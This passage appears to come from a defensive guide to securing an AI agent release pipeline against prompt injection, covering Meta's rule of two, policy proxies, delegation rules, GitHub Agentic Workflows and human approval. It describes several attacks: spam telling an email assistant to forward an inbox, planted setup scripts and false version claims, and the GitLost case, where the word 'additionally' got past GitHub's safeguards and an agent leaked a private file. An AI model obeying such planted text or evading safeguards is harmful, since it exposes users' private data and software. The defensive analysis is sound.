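- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

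Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives spam containing an instruction to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The designer can remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real data. To restrict C, the designer can let the assistant send only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

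In a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, Willison repeats his objection to Meta's diagram, which marks the combination of A and C as safe. He argues that an agent that reads untrusted input (A) and can change things (C) may do harm even without sensitive access. For example, the research agent in a shared workspace has no publishing token, but its changelog skill can edit the build script.

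Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes, or against less serious results of injection such as misinformation in the agent's response. In the running example, that response is the brief, and the release agent can publish a product that contains misinformation from it.

### Counting the properties along the path of the data

Two of Meta's other examples closely resemble the agents in the pipeline. One is a research assistant that browses the web from a sandbox without private data, so it has A and C. The other is an internal coding agent that can change production systems but reads only filtered input, so it has B and C. A team could build both, confirm that each passes, and then connect them into a system that has A, B and C.

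| | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive access | C: changes state or communicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Release agent, counted alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both agents, connected by the brief | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chain has every property that any of its agents has: {A, C} ∪ {B, C} = {A, B, C}.

This mistake is easy to make because the rule, as worded, counts properties within a session and treats a fresh context window as a new session. The release agent starts with a fresh context, but the harness then adds the brief, which may repeat a forum user's claim. The release agent therefore has A as well.

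Meta's text supports the stricter count. Meta's coding agent filters every data source in its context by who wrote it, and a brief based on public forums would not pass that filter. Meta also tells designers to stop an attack from completing the chain from A through B to C. The rule fails here only if the team assumes that a message from its own agent is trustworthy.

To count correctly, the team can trace data from each outside source through briefs, shared files and caches, adding the properties of every program the data reaches. Data may also flow the other way. If the release agent sends the research agent an error message that quotes private code, a web search for that message could leak the code.

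Counting the properties works as a warning, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker can do. For example, replacing the prose brief with three fixed fields greatly reduces the influence of untrusted text, but the chain still has all three properties.

### A policy proxy between the agent and its tools

The team could write the release agent's limits into its prompt, but the model that reads the attacker's text would then also be responsible for enforcing them. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, move enforcement to a proxy between the agent and its tools. A tool call goes through these steps:

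1. The agent proposes a call. The platform tells the proxy which agent is calling, so the agent can't pose as another.
2. The proxy identifies the operation, the resource and the arguments, and looks up the rules. The owner of the data sets the maximum permission. A separate policy for each agent can reduce that permission but never extend it. If no rule permits the call, the proxy refuses it.
3. The proxy permits the call, denies it or holds it for an outside decision. The result can depend on the arguments or on outside facts, such as whether a deployment would take place after hours.
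4. If the proxy permits the call, it can narrow the request before sending it on with a credential that the agent never sees. It then removes forbidden records and fields from the reply.

A rule could allow the release agent to install the library only if the version matches the one in the maintainers' advisory. The proxy would then block version 3.1, however confidently the model identified it as the patched version.

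Millstone and colleagues tested a prototype on 71 tasks in simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow, using four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They counted a security failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change went through. A language model judged whether the agents had completed the work.

| Result | No data-handling rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt, plus proxy |
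|---|---|---|---|
| Security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Requested task completed | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work completed safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules made the agents' answers more discreet but had little effect on what the agents read or changed. In a separate comparison with one model, a reviewer that read the agent's messages left a 58.6% failure rate, because it saw each message only after the tools had run. The proxy had no failures in that comparison.

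Part of the drop in completed tasks is intended, since the proxy was supposed to deny the requested operation in ten tasks and hold it in two. Only five of the 71 tasks involved calls that should have passed unchanged, so the test doesn't show how often a proxy would obstruct ordinary work. The improvement in security falls to 41.2 percentage points when each group of related tasks has equal weight. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, and the prototype is a simplified version of the company's production system, so an independent test would be useful.

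Some information still leaked. In four of the 1,065 runs with the full proxy, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a visible name and the organisation's usual address format. In another run, the agent searched a hidden field repeatedly and learned about its contents from the number of matches.

Millstone and colleagues also state that the proxy does not secure messages between agents. It receives the release agent's request to install 3.1 but not the forum comment that led to it.

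### Delegation that can only narrow authority

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, treat security as a property of the whole path from request to action. Their rules prevent an agent from gaining permissions by passing work to another. When agent *i* calls agent *j*, the permissions for the delegated work are:

- **Tools:** T(i→j) = T(i) ∩ T(j)
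- **Memory:** M(i→j) = M(i) ∩ M(j)
- **Budget:** B(i→j) = min(what *i* has left, the limit for *j*)
- **Approval:** action *a* needs approval if the rules for either *i* or *j* require it

The release agent can use only the tools and memory that both agents are allowed to use. Any approval requirement that applied to the research agent also applies to the release agent.

In the running example, the research agent can search the web and query the registry, while the release agent can edit files, run tests and request publication. Because these sets of tools don't overlap, the release agent would have no tools for the job if the research agent called it directly. An attacker who took over the research agent could not use the release agent's authority, but the legitimate upgrade would fail too.

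The team could solve this by having the harness start the release agent under the team's own authority. The release agent would get its tools back, and the brief would arrive as data instead of a delegation. The narrowing rules would then not stop the agent from acting on a false version number in the brief, because they limit which tools an agent can use, and installing a library is a permitted use.

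Tripathi and colleagues compared their system with a simpler one that checked the user's role and a list of allowed tools. The workload contained 1,936 actions, 842 of them unsafe.

| Result | Role and tool list | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened on unsafe actions | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Intervened on safe actions | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

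The system intervened in all 104 attempts to weaken the security rules by delegating to a less restricted agent. It did worst on attempts to escape the sandbox or reach the network, intervening in 34 of 43. Of the 798 interventions, 121 were requests for approval, not refusals.

The researchers built the workload themselves, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. Many of the misses came from tools and data that were described incorrectly or not at all. The mathematical guarantees hold only if those descriptions are right, and this dependence is also the main weakness of integrity labels.

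### GitHub's separation of proposing from doing

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies the same separation to changes in a repository. A developer describes the job in plain language, and a compiler turns the description into a GitHub Actions job with fixed permissions. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes how a change then reaches the repository:

1. The agent runs with read-only permissions. To change something, it submits a structured request, such as a request to open a pull request, and the system saves it.
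2. After the agent finishes, a separate job examines the saved requests for leaked secrets and malicious code. This job runs a language model with a security prompt. It has no write permissions and returns only pass or fail.
3. If the requests pass, other jobs carry them out. Each has write permission only for its own kind of operation.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists the available operations and their default limits, such as one comment or one pull request per run. A workflow's author can allow automatic merging, so the separation doesn't guarantee that a person sees a change before it takes effect.

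A release agent built this way could propose changing the library version but could not publish anything. The examining model might detect a planted script in the proposed code, but it would have no basis for flagging version 3.1 unless the team also gave it the maintainers' advisory.

In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the workflow in Noma's test read new issues, could read the organisation's private repositories and posted comments in reply. The researchers opened a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent copied a file from a private repository into a public comment. GitHub's safeguards blocked the attack at first, but adding the word "additionally" to the instructions got around them.

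Separating the agent from the writing job didn't prevent the leak, because posting a comment was a permitted operation and the agent chose the text. This one agent also had all three of Meta's properties. GitHub's limits on the number and type of operations help against spam, but a single permitted comment can contain a secret.

Tighter permissions would have stopped the attack described in The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. According to GitHub, a workflow can read other repositories only if its author configures a token with access to them. Without that token, the agent would have had no private file to post. *‘GitLost’* describes the flaw as having no code fix, which may be true of the model's susceptibility to planted instructions. Noma's advice, reported in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, includes giving agents minimal permissions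 and restricting what they can post publicly.

### What a person should approve

A person can supervise the steps that no rule covers, but only if they see the right evidence. For a release, the approver should see the actual file changes, the exact package to be published and a copy of the maintainers' advisory that the harness downloaded itself. The agent's summary is not enough, because planted instructions can tell the agent to leave a change out of it, as they did in the attack that NVIDIA's researchers built on Codex.

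The approver also needs to know where the recommendation came from. A screen that shows only "Upgrade to 3.1, recommended by the research agent" omits the original source. A more useful screen would show that 3.1 came from one anonymous forum comment and that the advisory lists 3.2.

The approval must apply only to what the person saw. Millstone and colleagues require that a held call stay unchanged while it waits and that the approval be tied to every part of the call that matters to the policy. If nobody approves the call before its deadline, the system denies it. Their experiment tested only whether the proxy held such calls, not how well the approval step works.

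Approval makes most sense for actions that are rare and hard to undo. Publishing is one, because customers may install a bad version before the team withdraws it. Adding a library or changing a build script is also worth reviewing. Running tests on a disposable machine doesn't need review, since the team can delete the machine.

Asking people for approval too often can make their approval worthless. Meta warns of users who blindly confirm a warning, and Millstone and colleagues warn that tired approvers may approve requests without reviewing them. Neither gives measurements, so we can only guess how many requests a person can handle before they stop reading them. Approvers might also stop paying attention because poisoned briefs are rare. In the Bayes example, about 466 good briefs pass the real check for every poisoned one.

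Millstone and colleagues suggest reviewing the policy when the number of requests rises. Some products are moving to automatic checks instead. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans. Rehberger's attack got past auto mode, so a team that relies on automatic checks still needs to keep the publishing token away from the agent.

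### The pipeline rebuilt

With all these measures in place, the running example works as follows:

1. The research agent works on its own disposable machine, with no credentials and no copy of the team's private code. It can browse the web and run its changelog skill.
2. The harness reduces the brief to the recommended version, whether there are breaking changes, and the severity of the security hole. It labels all three fields as untrusted and discards the rest.
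3. A small program downloads the maintainers' advisory from an address that the team chose in advance. If the advisory and the brief name different versions, the program stops the release and alerts a person. If they match, the pipeline uses the number from the advisory.
4. If there are no breaking changes, an ordinary script updates the version number. Otherwise, the release agent adapts the product's code on a clean machine. It can write only to the listed paths and has no network access or publishing token.
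5. A build job, which contains no model, copies the permitted changes into a fresh copy of the project, builds the product and runs the tests. It has no credentials and shares no cache with earlier stages.
6. A person reviews the changes and the advisory, then approves one package, identified by its hash.
7. The publisher checks the approval and the hash, then publishes that package without running any of its code.

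Suppose the research agent reads the page with the planted line about running a setup script. If it runs the script, the script finds no credentials or private code and is deleted along with the machine. The fixed fields keep the line out of the brief.

The line could still reach the release agent through a comment planted in the library's source code, which the agent has to read when it adapts the team's code. If the agent obeys, the download fails because the machine has no network access. A script that came with the library can run, but it finds no publishing token and can't change the build script. It can still insert a back door into the product's source code, and the tests or the approver may miss it.

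The false claim about version 3.1 gets through the fixed fields, but the program in step 3 stops it because the advisory lists 3.2.

The table shows what each layer does if the earlier ones fail.

| Layer | Planted setup script | False claim about version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Stop it | Let it through |
| Comparison with the advisory | Has no effect | Stops it |
| Restricted files and network | Block the download and limit the damage | Let it through |
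| No token on the agent's machine | Protects the token | Has no effect |
| Clean build and tests | May reveal a change to the product | Let it through, unless a test exploits the hole |
| Human approval | Stops it if the person notices the change | Stops it if the person reads the advisory |
| Publisher | Has no operation for running scripts | Publishes 3.1 if every earlier layer failed |

Least privilege offers almost no protection against the false claim, because the pipeline needs permission to install a library and publish the product to do its job. If the maintainers publish no advisory, the approver has to find other independent evidence or delay the release.

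Other attacks remain possible. If an attacker takes over the maintainers' account, the advisory and the library may both be malicious. The team would then publish a product containing the attacker's code, putting customers at risk even though the publishing token would be safe.

An attacker could also persuade the research agent that the library has no security hole. If the team upgrades only when the brief lists one, the product stays on the vulnerable version, and no later check runs because there is no release to check. The team can avoid this by having the program download the advisory every day, whatever the research agent reports. An attacker who keeps planting false versions can also repeatedly stop releases and wear down the person who handles the alerts.

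### What the restrictions cost

The policy checks take little time. In the test by Tripathi and colleagues, the median check took 33 milliseconds longer than with the simpler system. Starting clean machines and building without a shared cache may add minutes, and waiting for a person may add hours. If the release fixes a security flaw, customers keep running the vulnerable version during that wait.

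Restricting a machine can also stop an agent from working. GitHub reports that many coding agents are designed to have full access to the machine and break inside a simple container. It built a setup that lets the agent use the machine's existing compilers and other programs but restricts what it can change. A small team would have to adopt something similar or spend time maintaining its own.

The rules need upkeep too. A policy proxy needs a description of what each tool's arguments and replies mean, and most tools come without a machine-readable description of their replies. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers had one. Someone has to write the missing descriptions and update them when a tool changes, because an omitted field or operation leaves a gap in the policy.

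The release agent also becomes less convenient to use. It can't look up an unfamiliar error on the web or install a missing program, and a developer may have to step in when the library's source code doesn't explain a breaking change. A team that releases once a month can probably tolerate these delays. A team that releases several times a day could require human approval only for releases that change a library, a build script or the list of writable paths, and rely on the automatic checks for the rest.
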